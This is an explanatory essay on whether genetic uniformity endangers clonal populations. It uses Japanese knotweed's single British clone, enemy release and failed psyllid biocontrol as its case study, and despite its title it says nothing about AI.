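# Thriving clones and enemy release: when genetic uniformity has been safe, and whether copied minds would share that safety

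## Why is genetic uniformity thought dangerous, and what is enemy release?

A clone is the set of organisms descended from one individual through asexual reproduction. Its members are genetically identical apart from new mutations. Many plants clone themselves by sending up new shoots from their roots, regrowing from broken fragments, or making seed without fertilisation. Botanists call each stem or plant of a clone a ramet, so a grove of aspen trunks on one root system is one clone with many ramets. People also clone plants by growing them from cuttings or tubers.

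Biologists commonly regard this kind of uniformity as dangerous, mainly because they think uniform populations are more vulnerable to infection than diverse ones (King and Lively, 2012, *Does genetic diversity limit disease spread in natural host populations?*). Yet some clones cover wide areas or have lasted for a very long time. Japanese knotweed in Britain is the leading example. Whether such cases count against the common view depends on exactly what it claims and on whether the clones have ever faced the kind of enemy it concerns.

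### The monoculture argument

Here, an enemy is any herbivore, parasite or pathogen that harms the organism in question. The monoculture argument is that a uniform population is in danger because an enemy that can defeat one member can defeat them all. It comes from farming. Ganz and Ebert (2010), in *Benefits of host genetic diversity for resistance to infection*, credit the ecologist Charles Elton with first describing the effect in crops, in 1958. Gibson and Nguyen (2020), in *Does genetic diversity protect host populations from parasites?*, trace the name "monoculture effect" to devastating epidemics in crop monocultures.

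Two of those epidemics are the standard examples. From 1845, blight destroyed successive potato harvests in Ireland, where farmers grew the crop from tubers and relied heavily on a single variety, the Lumper. About a million people died in the resulting famine. In the 1950s and 1960s, the Gros Michel banana, also a clone, succumbed to Fusarium wilt, a fungal disease. According to Math4Science, growers replaced it with another clone, the Cavendish, which survived that wilt.

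Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. The members of the population share their defences.
2. Some enemy can defeat those defences.
3. That enemy arrives.
4. It spreads before the population can respond.

Members of a clone share the same defences almost by definition. Some enemy could probably defeat any organism's defences, although nobody may have seen the one that could defeat a particular clone's. Whether such an enemy will arrive and spread is much less certain, because that depends on distance, trade, weather and luck. Plant pathologists use a standard model called the disease triangle, in which disease develops only where a virulent pathogen, a susceptible host and a suitable environment come together (summarised in *Invasion triangle*, Perkins, Leger and Nowak, 2011). A clone that is wholly susceptible to a fungus can stay healthy for decades because the summers are too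 dry for the fungus.

Genetic uniformity also limits how a population can respond to disease. A sexual population that loses many members to a disease usually contains some that resist it, and their offspring can replace those that died. A clone has to rely on new mutations for resistance, unless people replant with something else.

The argument depends on a matched enemy, meaning one that can overcome the defences of one particular genotype and so of every member of that clone. This is a narrower category than a specialist enemy, which attacks one host species or a few close relatives. For example, the form of Fusarium wilt that ruined Gros Michel bananas spared Cavendish bananas. The genetic make-up of a stand may hardly affect generalist enemies, which attack many unrelated hosts. A grazing animal that eats fifty kinds of plant is unlikely to be put off by a mixture of four genotypes of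 one of them.

### A worked example

Lively (2010), in *The Effect of Host Genetic Diversity on Disease Spread*, turned the argument into a short calculation. Suppose that the infectious particles from each infected plant reach B other plants, and that the pathogen strain can infect only one genotype, which makes up a fraction g of the stand. If the particles land at random, the chance that any one of them reaches a plant it can infect is g. In a large stand, the average number of new infections per case, which epidemiologists write as R₀, is therefore

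R₀ = g × B

A disease can spread if R₀ is above 1. Below 1 it dies out.

If B is 3, then in a uniform stand of the susceptible genotype g is 1 and each case causes 3 more, so one infected plant leads to 3 new cases, then 9, then 27. In an even mixture of four genotypes, g is one quarter and each case causes only 0.75 new ones, so a chain that starts from one infected plant ends after four cases on average, counting the first. The pathogen is just as infectious in the mixture, but three quarters of its particles land on plants it cannot infect.

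A strain can spread only while g is above 1/B, here one third. Suppose one genotype makes up half of an uneven mixture. The strain that attacks it starts with an R₀ of 1.5 and spreads. But if the strain kills its hosts, their share of the stand falls, and the outbreak fades once that share drops below one third. Deaths also thin a uniform stand, but every survivor still has the susceptible genotype, so g stays at 1 and the outbreak doesn't fade in this way.

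The numbers in this example depend on random mixing. Real ramets tend to stand next to others of the same clone, and many plant diseases spread mostly to near neighbours, so a mixture planted in solid blocks would protect its members less well than one in which every plant's neighbours come from other clones.

It also assumes strict matching, in which each strain can infect only one genotype and each genotype can be infected by only one strain. If a strain could infect two of the four genotypes, R₀ in the mixture would be 1.5 and the disease would spread. If it could infect all four, the mixture would give no protection. Real infections vary a good deal in how specific they are. Paplauskas (2026), in *Conventional Wisdom Revised in Terms of a Diversity‐Uncertainty Model*, re-analysed 211 comparisons between more and less diverse populations of animals and bacteria, and concluded that the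 conventional view seems to hold only for parasites restricted to one host species. He used host range as a stand-in for genetic specificity, which few studies have measured directly, so his evidence is only suggestive.

The model also assumes that B stays the same however many hosts there are. In an appendix, Lively tried the standard epidemic model instead, in which contacts rise with the number of hosts, and the protection weakened. Diversity lowers the share of hosts susceptible to a given strain, but spread in this model depends on their number, so a four-genotype mixture with four times as many plants is as exposed to that strain as the original uniform stand. In a very large population, the disease spreads whatever the mixture.

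### What uniformity costs when no matched enemy is present

In this model, uniformity is harmful only when the matched strain is present. Other strains cannot infect the clone, however many ramets it has.

Uniformity can even be an advantage. Suppose exactly one of the four possible strains arrives, each with equal probability. The uniform stand has a three in four chance of no infections at all, and a one in four chance that the strain matches it and spreads with an R₀ of 3. In the mixture, the strain can always infect some of the plants, and its R₀ is always 0.75. The average R₀ is the same for both (a quarter of 3 is 0.75), but it varies only in the uniform stand. The risk to the uniform stand grows as more strains arrive. A match has a probability of one half when two of the four strains are present and is certain when all four are, while in the mixture each strain still fails to sustain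 itself.

Ganz and Ebert tested this logic on *Daphnia magna*, a water flea that reproduces by cloning in the laboratory. They exposed populations descended from either one clone or ten to gut parasites. When the fleas faced a single strain of any of three parasite species, diversity did not reduce infection. The ten-clone populations had slightly more infection, but the difference was well within chance. They then exposed populations to up to four strains of one parasite, collected in four countries. Infection became more common as the number of strains rose, and overall it was more common in the one-clone populations.

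Uniform populations should have varied more from jar to jar, since some clones would happen to resist a given strain and others would not, but Ganz and Ebert found that pattern only in the jars with three strains. Their populations were also small and followed for a month or less, which gives little evidence of what happens to a clone over a century. Still, the main result fits the arithmetic, in which the harm from uniformity depends on how many kinds of enemy get in.

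### Enemy release

When people carry a plant or animal from its native range, where it evolved or spread naturally, to an introduced range, it often leaves many of its enemies behind. Enemy release is a reduction in enemy pressure that follows a species' move to a new range and contributes to its success there. Elton's 1958 book on invasions is also an early source for this idea. The best-known modern statement of it is a 2002 paper by Ryan Keane and Michael Crawley, who argued that natural enemies hold plant populations in check, that an introduced plant suffers less from them than its native competitors do, and that this lets its population grow faster.

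Enemy release requires both that a species face less pressure from enemies in its new range and that this relief contribute to its success. Counting the insects missing from the new range establishes only that the pressure has fallen. Colautti et al. (2004) therefore argued against assuming any simple relationship between release and the vigour or abundance of an introduced species.

Dickie, Allen and Waller (2025), in *When the novelty wears off*, point out that the enemy release hypothesis also assumes enemies with some degree of host specificity and a limited ability to disperse. Generalists in the new range can feed on a newcomer much as generalists did in the old one, so a newcomer without specialist enemies has little to escape from. And a fungus that travels in the same crate as its host, or blows across the sea a few years later, can attack the host as it did before.

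For enemy release to last, local enemies must also be slow to replace the ones left behind. Dickie and colleagues use the term "enemy accumulation" for the process by which an introduced species gradually gains enemies, either because they arrive later from elsewhere or because those already present adapt to it. A plant with close relatives in its new range is likely to accumulate enemies, since the herbivores and pathogens that live on those relatives need to adapt only a little to attack it. So is a plant that people keep shipping along busy trade routes. One analysis they cite suggests that release may last as little as fifty years.

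The new range may also hold enemies that are new to the species. Ecologists call the resulting check on newcomers biotic resistance, and Perkins and colleagues contrast this hypothesis with enemy release. Both effects can act on the same plant at once, so we can't judge how heavily it is attacked just from knowing that it has lost its old enemies.

Enemy release affects only one premise of the monoculture argument, that a matched enemy arrives. Members of a released clone still share the same defences, and an enemy able to defeat them may still exist on another continent. Release also works for whole species, so a genetically diverse population carried across the same ocean would lose the same specialist enemies. The success of a released clone is therefore not evidence that cloning protects against disease. It shows that a uniform population can do well while its matched enemies are elsewhere,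 which the four-genotype example already implies.

However, a clone's success does not establish enemy release. Dickie and colleagues argue that many invasive plants carry heavy loads of generalist enemies but dominate anyway because they grow fast enough to outpace the damage. A clone could thrive in the same way. It could also thrive because the climate does not suit its pathogens, or because it happens to have defences that the local strains cannot yet overcome. These explanations imply different futures for the clone, and researchers can tell them apart only by observing its actual enemies.

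### Which claim would a thriving clone refute?

Warnings about genetic uniformity conflate at least three claims: that it always ends in collapse, that it raises the risk of disease, and that it makes losses larger when they occur. A healthy clone is much stronger evidence against some of these claims than against others.

The claim that uniformity always ends in collapse is the easiest to attack. If it sets a time limit, one clone that outlives the limit refutes it. Without a limit, no living clone can refute it, because any of them might still collapse later, so the claim has little content. The monoculture argument does not depend on this claim, because under its premises collapse requires the arrival of an enemy, which may never happen.

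The claim that uniformity raises risk is about how often harm occurs. In the one-strain example above, three uniform stands in four never suffer an infection, and someone who saw only those three would conclude that uniformity is harmless. Thriving clones present a similar selection problem, because the clones that died out early are mostly unavailable for study. A fair test would count both failures and successes among uniform and diverse populations that faced comparable enemies, and a single clone, however spectacular, is only one case in that count.

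The claim about larger losses concerns what happens once an enemy breaks through. In the four-genotype example, one strain can kill at most a quarter of the mixture but all of the uniform stand. *A Conceptual Disease Cycle Model* gives this version of the conventional wisdom, that uniform populations tend to suffer extremely large epidemics, whereas King and Lively write of vulnerability to infection.

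The risk of disease and the size of the losses it causes do not always change together. Lively describes an earlier model by Springbett and colleagues (2003), in which diversity left the average R₀ unchanged but could make epidemics less severe when they occurred. The hosts in that model differed in how susceptible they were to a single strain, but none was completely resistant, so no host was a dead end for the pathogen. *Genetic resistance and specificity in sister taxa of Daphnia* describes a different trade-off, raised by Van Baalen and Beekman, in which a diverse group can expect to lose less from infection but is open to a larger range of parasites, and the smaller losses may not make up for the extra infections. A uniform population could therefore fall ill less often than a diverse one and still be the worse choice for anyone who mainly wants to avoid ruin.

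The evidence on variability is weaker than the evidence on averages. Paplauskas recounts that a well-known honeybee study suggested genetic diversity protects colonies against unusually heavy infection, but later experiments struggled to reproduce the finding. The claim about larger losses can be tested only on clones that have met a matched enemy, however long other clones have lived or however far they have spread.

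## How did a single knotweed plant spread across Britain?

Japanese knotweed is a perennial herb from East Asia that dies back each winter and regrows from rhizomes (underground stems). Botanists have moved it between genera, so some call it *Fallopia japonica* and others *Reynoutria japonica*. Its tall lowland form, var. *japonica*, spread across Britain. A dwarf mountain form also reached Europe but seldom grows wild there.

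### From Leiden to Maesteg

The German physician Philipp von Siebold returned to Europe in 1830 after eight years in Japan, bringing a large plant collection that included knotweed. The Garden History Blog's *More than just a knotty problem…* (2018), which draws on research by the botanists John Bailey and Ann Conolly, traces the plant's route to Britain from the nursery he opened in Leiden in 1841. Knotweed won a gold medal in 1847 as the year's best ornamental introduction, and Siebold's 1848 list priced it at 500 francs, as much as 500 wisterias. He sent a living plant to Kew in August 1850. Edinburgh's botanic garden got one from a nursery in Kingston in 1854, so by then British nurserymen were passing it on too.

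Sources differ on the decade of introduction. Lee, Endriss and Blossey (2026), in *Species Identity Drives Geographic Variation in Leaf Traits and Palatability*, put the plant's arrival in Europe in the 1840s. The GB Non-Native Species Secretariat's *Japanese Knotweed* gives 1849, which can't be right if Siebold was selling it in 1848. The date could also be 1825, when the Horticultural Society's garden at Chiswick had a plant that botanists now accept as the first living knotweed in Europe. Drawings suggest it was a Chinese strain. It grew poorly, flowered once in twenty years and probably left no descendants. The date depends partly on whether one counts the first living plant, the first sale or the start of the population that survives today.

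The date of the plant's escape is also uncertain. *The Day of the Knotweed* (Harper's, 2015) says it escaped from Kew at some point in the 1850s, but the first record of it growing wild in Britain is from Maesteg, South Wales, in 1886. Both could be true, since a plant can grow wild for years before a botanist records it.

Meanwhile, gardeners were planting knotweed on purpose. In *Japanese knotweed*, Griffiths quotes an 1884 gardening book that called it "a capital plant for the small town garden". William Robinson, an influential garden writer, recommended it for naturalising in wild places but later warned in the 1894 edition of the same book that it could overrun other plants.

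All this points to one main supplier, but it doesn't show that Siebold's stock was a single plant. He could have brought back several or received more later.

### How botanists established that it was one clone

The first clue that Britain's Japanese knotweed was a single clone was its sex. Some plants of the species are hermaphrodite and produce both pollen and seed, while others are male-sterile and can set seed but make no working pollen. Grimsby (2007) notes that nobody had observed a male-fertile var. *japonica* in Britain. This is consistent with a single clone, but equally consistent with several different male-sterile clones.

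Michelle Hollingsworth, then at the University of Leicester, therefore compared the plants' DNA. She used RAPD markers, a method in which short pieces of DNA called primers attach to matching sequences, and a chemical reaction copies the stretches between them. Each plant yields a pattern of fragments of different lengths, and members of one clone should yield the same pattern. In *Clonal Growth and Hybridisation in Some Invasive Fallopia spp* (1998), Hollingsworth concluded that the whole British population of var. *japonica* appeared to be one clone. Every sample she examined from Europe and North America had the same genotype. Hollingsworth and Bailey (2000) presented the case in a journal article, *Evidence for massive clonal growth in the invasive weed Fallopia japonica*, which later researchers usually cite for the single clone.

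Identical patterns could also mean that the markers were too coarse to tell clones apart. A study of one site, on the River Kelvin in Glasgow, makes that less likely, because the method could tell other knotweed clones apart. Hollingsworth, Hollingsworth and colleagues (1998), in *The use of molecular markers to study patterns of genotypic diversity*, used RAPDs and a second type of marker and found one genotype of Japanese knotweed there but two of its larger relative, giant knotweed. Hollingsworth's thesis also reports many genotypes among hybrids of the two species.

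RAPDs can still miss mutations because they sample a small part of the genome, and a mutation changes the pattern only if it affects a site where a primer attaches or the length of a fragment between two such sites. Two ramets with identical patterns may therefore differ by mutations that have built up since the 1840s, and a few of those could affect how the plants grow or resist disease.

A survey can also miss a rare clone. If a second clone made up one stand in a hundred, a survey of 100 randomly chosen stands would miss it about 37% of the time. The marker evidence therefore supports the claim that one clone dominates Britain much more strongly than the claim that it is the only one there.

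### Spread by fragments

A knotweed rhizome can grow more than a metre sideways before it turns upwards and starts a new clump of stems. If the rhizome breaks, even a fragment one centimetre long and weighing 0.7 grams can grow into a separate plant. Pieces of stem can also regrow, and those of var. *japonica* do so better in water than in soil.

Knotweed spread across Britain mainly because people moved it. According to the GB Non-Native Species Secretariat, the plant spreads through deliberate or accidental human activity, except along rivers, where floods wash pieces downstream. It grows where people have dumped garden waste or topsoil. This suits a clone, because a single fragment can start a new stand without a mate.

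The clone has spread across Britain in small patches, with the heaviest growth in towns. *Fallopia japonica, F. sachalinensis & F. x bohemica*, a species account from the Botanical Society of Britain and Ireland, gives records from about 2,500 of the ten-kilometre squares that botanists use for mapping. Allowing up to one hectare per square, the society estimated that knotweed covers between 1,000 and 3,000 hectares of the UK, but questioned whether that was anywhere near the truth. If it is, knotweed covers about 0.01% of the land in those squares.

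The plants set seed when a related species pollinates them. In Britain the pollen usually comes from Russian vine, a common garden climber, and the resulting hybrids rarely establish themselves. Chromosome counts suggest that knotweed seedlings in general seldom survive in the wild. Seedlings that botanists have raised from British seed have a wide range of chromosome numbers, whereas nearly all established wild plants have 44, 66 or 88.

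### One genotype in many habitats

Knotweed grows on riverbanks, railway clinker, rubble and waste ground, and occasionally in woodland. On Long Island, New York, it also grows on beaches and at the edges of salt marshes. A clone has to occupy such a range of habitats with a single genotype, whereas a sexual species might have many, each suited to its own habitat.

In 1965 the botanist Herbert Baker proposed that some weeds succeed because they have a "general-purpose genotype", one that copes with many environments. Such a genotype should be highly plastic, meaning that it can develop differently in different conditions, for instance by growing many short stems on one site and a few tall ones on another.

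In *General‐purpose genotypes and evolution of higher plasticity in clonality underlie knotweed invasion*, Wang, Liao and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in two common gardens in China. A common garden grows plants of different origin in one place, so that researchers can trace lasting differences to the plants and not the site. They collected rhizomes along transects of about 2,000 kilometres in China, Europe and North America, and from a smaller area around Nagasaki in Japan, the suspected source of the introduced plants. After excluding hybrids and plants that failed to sprout, they had 55 populations from the native range (50 Chinese and 5 Japanese) and 73 from the introduced range (46 European and 27 North American).

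The team first grew all the plants in the same glasshouse for a season, which should have weakened any lingering effects of where they came from. In March 2022 they planted trimmed pieces of rhizome in identical pots at two sites, one in Shanghai, near the middle of the native range, and the other in tropical Xishuangbanna, near its southern limit. They counted the ramets in each pot, measured height, stem diameter and leaf size, and weighed the year's growth above ground. They measured the plasticity of each group of plants by how much it differed between the two sites.

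All four groups, native and introduced, produced about the same weight of growth, but the Chinese plants grew fewer, taller and thicker stems (ramets) than the Japanese and introduced plants. The difference between the Chinese plants and all the others accounted for 48% of the variation in the number of ramets, compared with about 0.1% for the difference between Japanese and introduced plants. So the clone probably already produced many stems before it left Japan. If Wang and colleagues had sampled native plants only from China, they could easily have mistaken an old difference within Asia for evolution in Europe.

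The same team had earlier found that introduced knotweed grew larger than native knotweed in the field. That advantage disappeared in the gardens, so it presumably came from the places where the plants were growing, which differ in soil, climate and enemies.

Introduced plants differed from Japanese ones in one respect that could help a clone spread. The number of ramets they produced changed more between the two gardens. Wang and colleagues interpret this as evolution after the introduction. The effect is statistically clear but small, accounting for 0.7% of the variation. If the 73 introduced populations are a single clone, they are repeated samples of one genotype. The plant Siebold took from Japan may already have been more plastic than the average of the five Japanese populations in the experiment, in which case the difference need not have evolved after the introduction. Wang and colleagues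 acknowledge that they sampled few Japanese populations and could not confirm the exact source.

Later crossing could also have altered the introduced plants. Wang and colleagues think this unlikely because the introduced and Japanese plants all share one type of chloroplast DNA, which none of the Chinese plants had. But Hollingsworth found that knotweeds inherit their chloroplasts mainly from the mother, so a seedling of the original plant would usually have the same type whatever its father was. Wang's team did screen out hybrids with giant knotweed, the most likely father, by measuring genome size, but this doesn't rule out every other possible father.

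The gardens partly support the idea of a general-purpose genotype. The introduced clone was prolific and readily adjusted its number of stems, but it was less plastic than the Chinese plants in height, stem thickness and total weight. The gardens also had climates outside the range found in Europe and North America, and the potted plants faced no competitors. We don't know how other genotypes would have fared with the same help from nurserymen. The Chiswick plant may have been another genotype that failed, but a single sickly specimen in a bog garden is weak evidence.

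### Can a clone adapt?

Apart from new mutations, members of a clone might also differ in ways that do not involve the DNA sequence. Cells carry chemical marks on their DNA that affect which genes are active, and plants can pass some of these marks to their offspring. If the marks persist when a new plant grows from a rhizome fragment, plants of the same clone could inherit different responses to salt or drought.

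In *Rapid phenotypic differentiation in the iconic Japanese knotweed s.l. invading novel habitats*, Yuan, Pigliucci and Richards (2024) looked for such inherited differences on Long Island. They cut up rhizomes from four beaches, four marshes and four roadsides, then planted pieces of each rhizome at its home site and at one site in each of the other two habitats. Locally adapted plants should do better at their home site than plants brought in from elsewhere.

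The results were mixed. In marshes, marsh plants weighed more than plants brought in from other habitats, but they didn't survive better. Beach and roadside plants survived better in their own habitats but grew no larger. Only 390 of the 1,287 plants (about 30%) were alive at the end, so the size comparisons leave out most of them.

Even a clear result would not have shown that chemical marks were responsible. Earlier genetic work had found the single *japonica* genotype at three of the twelve sites and six hybrid genotypes across six others, so some of the differences between sites could be genetic differences between hybrid clones. Yuan and colleagues leave open whether the cause was genetic. Inherited non-genetic variation may plausibly have helped knotweed spread, but neither experiment demonstrates that it did.

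### Which knotweeds are one clone?

*New insights into the phylogenetic relationships of Japanese knotweed* (Desjardins, Bailey and colleagues, 2023) describes var. *japonica* as a single female clone throughout Europe. Not every invasive knotweed is a single clone. Giant knotweed reached Britain soon after Siebold's plant, and the two had produced a hybrid, Bohemian knotweed, by the 1870s. Nurserymen sold it as well, and by 1901 one catalogue was offering a "new mammoth species" sixteen feet tall. In Britain the hybrid has probably also spread mostly by fragments, but from many starting points, because the parents crossed more than once and some of the hybrids are fertile.

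In North America, most introduced populations of Japanese knotweed seem to come from the European genotype or from a very small group of founders, according to Lee and colleagues, yet historical and molecular work points to several introductions. These could all have been shipments of Siebold's clone, which would have added no genetic diversity. Other evidence suggests that the North American plants are genetically diverse. Botanists have reported male-fertile var. *japonica* in the eastern United States, and studies in New England have found signs of reproduction by seed.

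VanWallendael and colleagues found differences in the DNA sequences of North American plants, but Wang and colleagues doubt that all of these were differences between plants. Var. *japonica* has eight sets of chromosomes, so one plant can carry several versions of the same gene. With shallow sequencing, which reads each stretch of DNA only a few times, researchers may detect different versions in two ramets of one clone and mistake them for two genotypes. RAPDs can cause the opposite error by making different plants look identical.

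The hybrid also complicates any claim that knotweed succeeds because it is uniform. The single clone spread across Britain without sex, but sexual reproduction has since produced the hybrid, which is a stronger competitor. In *Hybridization increases invasive knotweed success*, Parepa, Fischer and colleagues (2014) grew both parent species and the hybrid among native plants. The hybrid grew better than either parent and suppressed the natives more. It is also harder to kill and regrows more readily from fragments, with 61% of pieces sprouting in one set of trials against 39% for var. *japonica*.

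At two British sites, Hollingsworth found evidence that hybrids had crossed again with var. *japonica*, the clone that lacks males. One of the apparent offspring was male-fertile, and she suggested that such plants could be a step towards a Japanese knotweed that makes its own pollen.

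## Did knotweed succeed because it left its enemies behind?

When Siebold's knotweed left Japan, most of the species that live on it stayed behind. Cao, Liao and colleagues (2025) report in *Cross-continental variation of herbivore resistance in a global plant invader* that more than 180 natural enemies attack the plant in East Asia. They include leaf beetles, a leaf-rolling weevil, a sawfly and a sap-sucking insect called a psyllid, and several of the most damaging are specialists. Rusts and leaf-spot fungi attack it too. But a 2010 survey in western North America found no specialist herbivores on knotweed.

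The plant therefore lost many enemies. This counts as enemy release only if knotweed would have spread less with those enemies present.

### Less damage and larger stands

Irimia, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Continental Shifts of Ecological Strategy in a Global Plant Invader*, surveyed 50 knotweed populations along a transect of about 2,000 kilometres in each of China, Europe and the United States. At every site they picked five stems at regular intervals, measured their height and thickness, and counted the stems in the square metre around each. They also took five leaves from each stem, estimated how much of the leaf area herbivores had eaten, and recorded whether the plant had lesions caused by pathogens.

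| | Europe | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Leaf area lost to herbivores, compared with China | 79% lower | 76% lower |
| Plants with pathogen lesions (91% in China) | 14% | 17% |
| Standing biomass, compared with China | 474% higher | 300% higher |

"Standing biomass" here is an estimated volume of stem per square metre, not a weight. Irimia and colleagues treated each stem as a cone, so for each stand

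volume = stems per m² × π × (diameter / 2)² × height / 3

The volume estimate multiplies height, crowding and the square of diameter, so moderate differences in each produce a large difference in volume. Stems 41% taller, 41% thicker and 41% more crowded than the Chinese stems would give about four times the volume, which is the American figure.

In both introduced ranges, the leaves were also less tough than in China and contained less lignin, a woody substance that makes leaves hard to digest. One would expect this of plants that put less into defence because little attacks them. Irimia and colleagues concluded that enemy release, together with new habitat conditions, might have driven the changes.

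### Season, site and hybrids

The difference in survey dates probably exaggerates the gap in damage, although nobody can say by how much. Irimia and colleagues surveyed Europe and the United States between 30 May and 19 June 2019, but China between 8 July and 16 August 2020. Leaves collect holes and lesions as the season goes on, so the Chinese plants had several more weeks to acquire them. The team describes each survey as falling within the local peak growing season, but the Chinese sites also lay further south than nearly all the others, so their shoots had probably emerged earlier. The later survey can't explain why the Chinese plants were smaller, because they also had longer to grow.

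Hybrids are a smaller problem. The team accidentally sampled Bohemian knotweed, a more vigorous hybrid, in 18 of the 50 American populations, 6 of the 50 European ones and none of the Chinese ones. If hybrids were responsible for the extra growth, the American stands should have been the largest, but the European stands were largest, by about 43%. Irimia and colleagues also found only minor differences between the hybrid and Japanese knotweed within each range.

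Differences between the sites are harder to rule out. The Chinese populations grew in poorer soil and deeper shade, with hotter and wetter summers, and knotweed does less well under a closed canopy. Any of these conditions could have kept the Chinese plants small. Within each range, climate, soil and shade together typically explained only 10% to 20% of the variation in the plants, and less than 5% of the variation in biomass in Europe. These low figures don't rule out a larger effect between continents, because conditions differ more between China and Europe than they do within Europe. The climates of the three ranges also overlap so little that the statistical analysis can't fully separate the effect of climate from everything else that differs between continents.

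European and American plants also had about the same relief from herbivores and pathogens, yet differed considerably in size, so something other than enemies must affect how large a stand grows.

Comparing stands within China would help. If enemies hold knotweed back, heavily attacked stands there should be smaller than lightly attacked ones on similar soil. Irimia and colleagues tested whether climate, soil and shade predicted plant size within each range, but not whether damage did. Their 150 populations therefore provide only three data points on the link between damage and size, one for each range.

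### China or Japan?

The introduced clone came from Japan, and Irimia and colleagues note that Chinese knotweeds are not closely related to it. They could not measure Japanese plants in the field, so they could not rule out that plants in the source region look much like the European ones.

Maurel, Fujiyoshi and colleagues (2013), in *Biogeographic comparisons of herbivore attack, growth and impact of Japanese knotweed*, made the more relevant comparison, between wild stands in Japan and France. The French plants had far fewer plant-eating enemies and much less leaf damage. They also grew larger and had a much stronger effect on the plants around them. So the difference is in the same direction whether the native plants are Chinese or Japanese.

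However, all the French plants had eight sets of chromosomes and all the Japanese ones had four. Extra sets of chromosomes often make a plant's cells larger and can change its growth and chemistry, so they might explain some of the difference in size and perhaps some of the difference in damage. Maurel and colleagues found no Japanese plants with eight sets, so they could not separate the effect of chromosome number from the effect of place.

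Each survey partly makes up for the other's weakness. China has knotweed with eight sets of chromosomes, and Irimia and colleagues got similar results when they repeated their main analysis of plant types using only such plants. Chromosome number is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation. The choice of China can't be the whole explanation either, because Maurel and colleagues found the same pattern without it. But neither team compared the clone with eight-set plants from its source region, and both compared places that differ in many ways besides the enemies present.

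### Did introduced plants lose their defences?

European plants might also suffer less damage because they are less palatable, which would mean that some of the difference comes from the plants themselves rather than from where they grow. They could also be more palatable. The evolution of increased competitive ability hypothesis predicts that a plant freed from its enemies will evolve weaker defences and put more resources into growth, so introduced plants should suffer more damage than native ones when both face the same insects.

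Cao and colleagues tested this in the Shanghai and Xishuangbanna gardens where Wang and colleagues had compared the growth of the same 128 populations. They applied no insecticide, so that local insects could feed freely. In July 2022 they estimated the share of each plant's leaf area that beetles and caterpillars had eaten, then measured the leaves' thickness, toughness and chemistry.

The introduced plants were not generally less resistant. In Shanghai, caterpillars ate more of the Chinese plants than of the European or North American ones. In Xishuangbanna, beetles did the same, but caterpillars ate more of the European plants than of the Chinese ones. In both gardens, the Chinese plants had thinner leaves than the introduced plants.

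Introduced and Japanese plants did not differ significantly in damage or in any leaf trait. That similarity, and the fact that the introduced plants are clones, suggest that Siebold's plant already had roughly the defences its descendants have now. If Cao and colleagues had grown only Chinese plants for comparison, they might have concluded that knotweed evolved stronger defences after reaching Europe.

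But the comparison with Japan is weak. It rests on five populations, with 34 plants in Shanghai and 25 in Xishuangbanna, so the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. The insects that did most of the damage were also not knotweed specialists, so the results provide little evidence about resistance to the specialists the plant left behind. An earlier greenhouse experiment in Europe by Rouifed and colleagues (2018), which Cao and colleagues summarise, had a similar result. Five French populations matched five Japanese ones in leaf thickness, stem stiffness and defensive chemicals, but had tougher leaves.

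Given the garden results, some of the gap in damage between China and Europe could reflect inherited differences between Chinese and Japanese plants rather than the move to Europe. The gap in size disappeared in the gardens, so it probably comes from the plants' surroundings, of which enemies are only one part.

### Giving the enemy back

A cleaner test would change only the enemies. In Asia, researchers could protect some stands from insects and fungi and leave others exposed. In Europe or North America, they could introduce an enemy. People do this in classical biological control, releasing an enemy from a pest's native range to reduce the pest.

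If the enemy became as common as it is in Japan and knotweed declined, the case for enemy release would be much stronger. If knotweed did not decline, losing that enemy probably never mattered much. But if the enemy dies out, enemy release has not really been tested.

The Japanese beetle, a generalist that eats knotweed in Japan, reached North America by accident around 1916 and now feeds on knotweed there too. Irimia and colleagues cite measurements of 6.5% of leaf area lost to the beetle in North America and 40% in Japan, so an enemy that rejoins knotweed does not necessarily do as much damage as it did at home.

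The deliberate attempt uses the knotweed psyllid, *Aphalara itadori*, which drinks the plant's sap both as a young insect and as an adult. Britain, then a member of the European Union, approved its release in 2010, the first such approval in the EU for an insect to control a weed. It feeds only on the invasive knotweeds. Researchers collected the original line in 2004 on Kyushu, the Japanese island that includes Nagasaki, the suspected home of the clone. A second line, from Hokkaido in the north, does best on giant knotweed.

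The British releases achieved little. Thomas's *Biological control of invasive weeds* describes five years of monitoring, followed by releases at humid riverside sites in 2015 and 2016 to help the psyllid establish. Wood, Djeddour and colleagues at CABI, the intergovernmental research organisation that ran the British programme, reported in *Updates on Biocontrol Initiatives for Great Britain* (2024) that too few psyllids survived the winter for the population to persist or affect the plant.

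Releases in North America have been no more successful. Jones, Smith and Bourchier (2026), in *The Phenology of Aphalara itadori in Canada*, report that over 200,000 psyllids have been released in three Canadian provinces since 2014. Releases in the United States and the Netherlands followed in 2020. They report that in all these programmes, including the British one, the insects survive their first winter and lay many eggs in spring, but the populations generally die out within two generations and have never become dense enough to control the weed.

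Andersen and Elkinton (2023), in *Climate suitability analyses compare the distributions of invasive knotweeds*, also knew of no place where the psyllid had established, which they defined as surviving for at least three years without further releases. Where observers found psyllids after a release, the density and weight of the knotweed had not decreased.

The psyllid's fertility gives some idea of how harsh its new surroundings are. A female lays about 650 eggs, of which perhaps 325 are female. The population holds steady if one of those 325 survives to lay as many eggs herself, a survival rate of 0.3%. If the population keeps shrinking, the survival rate must be lower than that, unless females in the wild lay far fewer eggs.

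### Why the psyllid dies out

Predators are probably part of the reason that psyllids released to control knotweed have had limited success in establishing themselves. Andersen and Elkinton (2022), in *Predation and Climate Limit Establishment Success of the Kyushu Strain*, put psyllids on knotweed in the north-eastern United States inside closed or open mesh sleeves. The populations lasted only in the closed sleeves, which kept predators out. Closed sleeves also keep psyllids in, so some of those in the open sleeves may have left rather than been eaten. But *Establishment of the biological control agent Aphalara itadori is limited* reports two field experiments in Ontario that point the same way, with predators having a significant effect on the survival of young psyllids.

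The Ontario team also found that young psyllids survived much better on young leaves than on old ones, so they recommended releasing the insects shortly after knotweed is cut or treated with herbicide, when it puts out fresh growth. This may help the psyllids, but cutting and herbicide also weaken knotweed, which makes the experiment harder to interpret.

Climate is another obstacle. Andersen and Elkinton used records of where knotweed grows in North America and Europe to find which parts of Japan have a similar climate. The Kyushu line's home region was a poor match for both continents. An earlier model built with different software had predicted a good match for North America, so such forecasts are somewhat uncertain. But the insect's failures fit the less favourable forecast. Summer days at the release sites in the north-eastern United States may also have been too hot for its young to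 develop.

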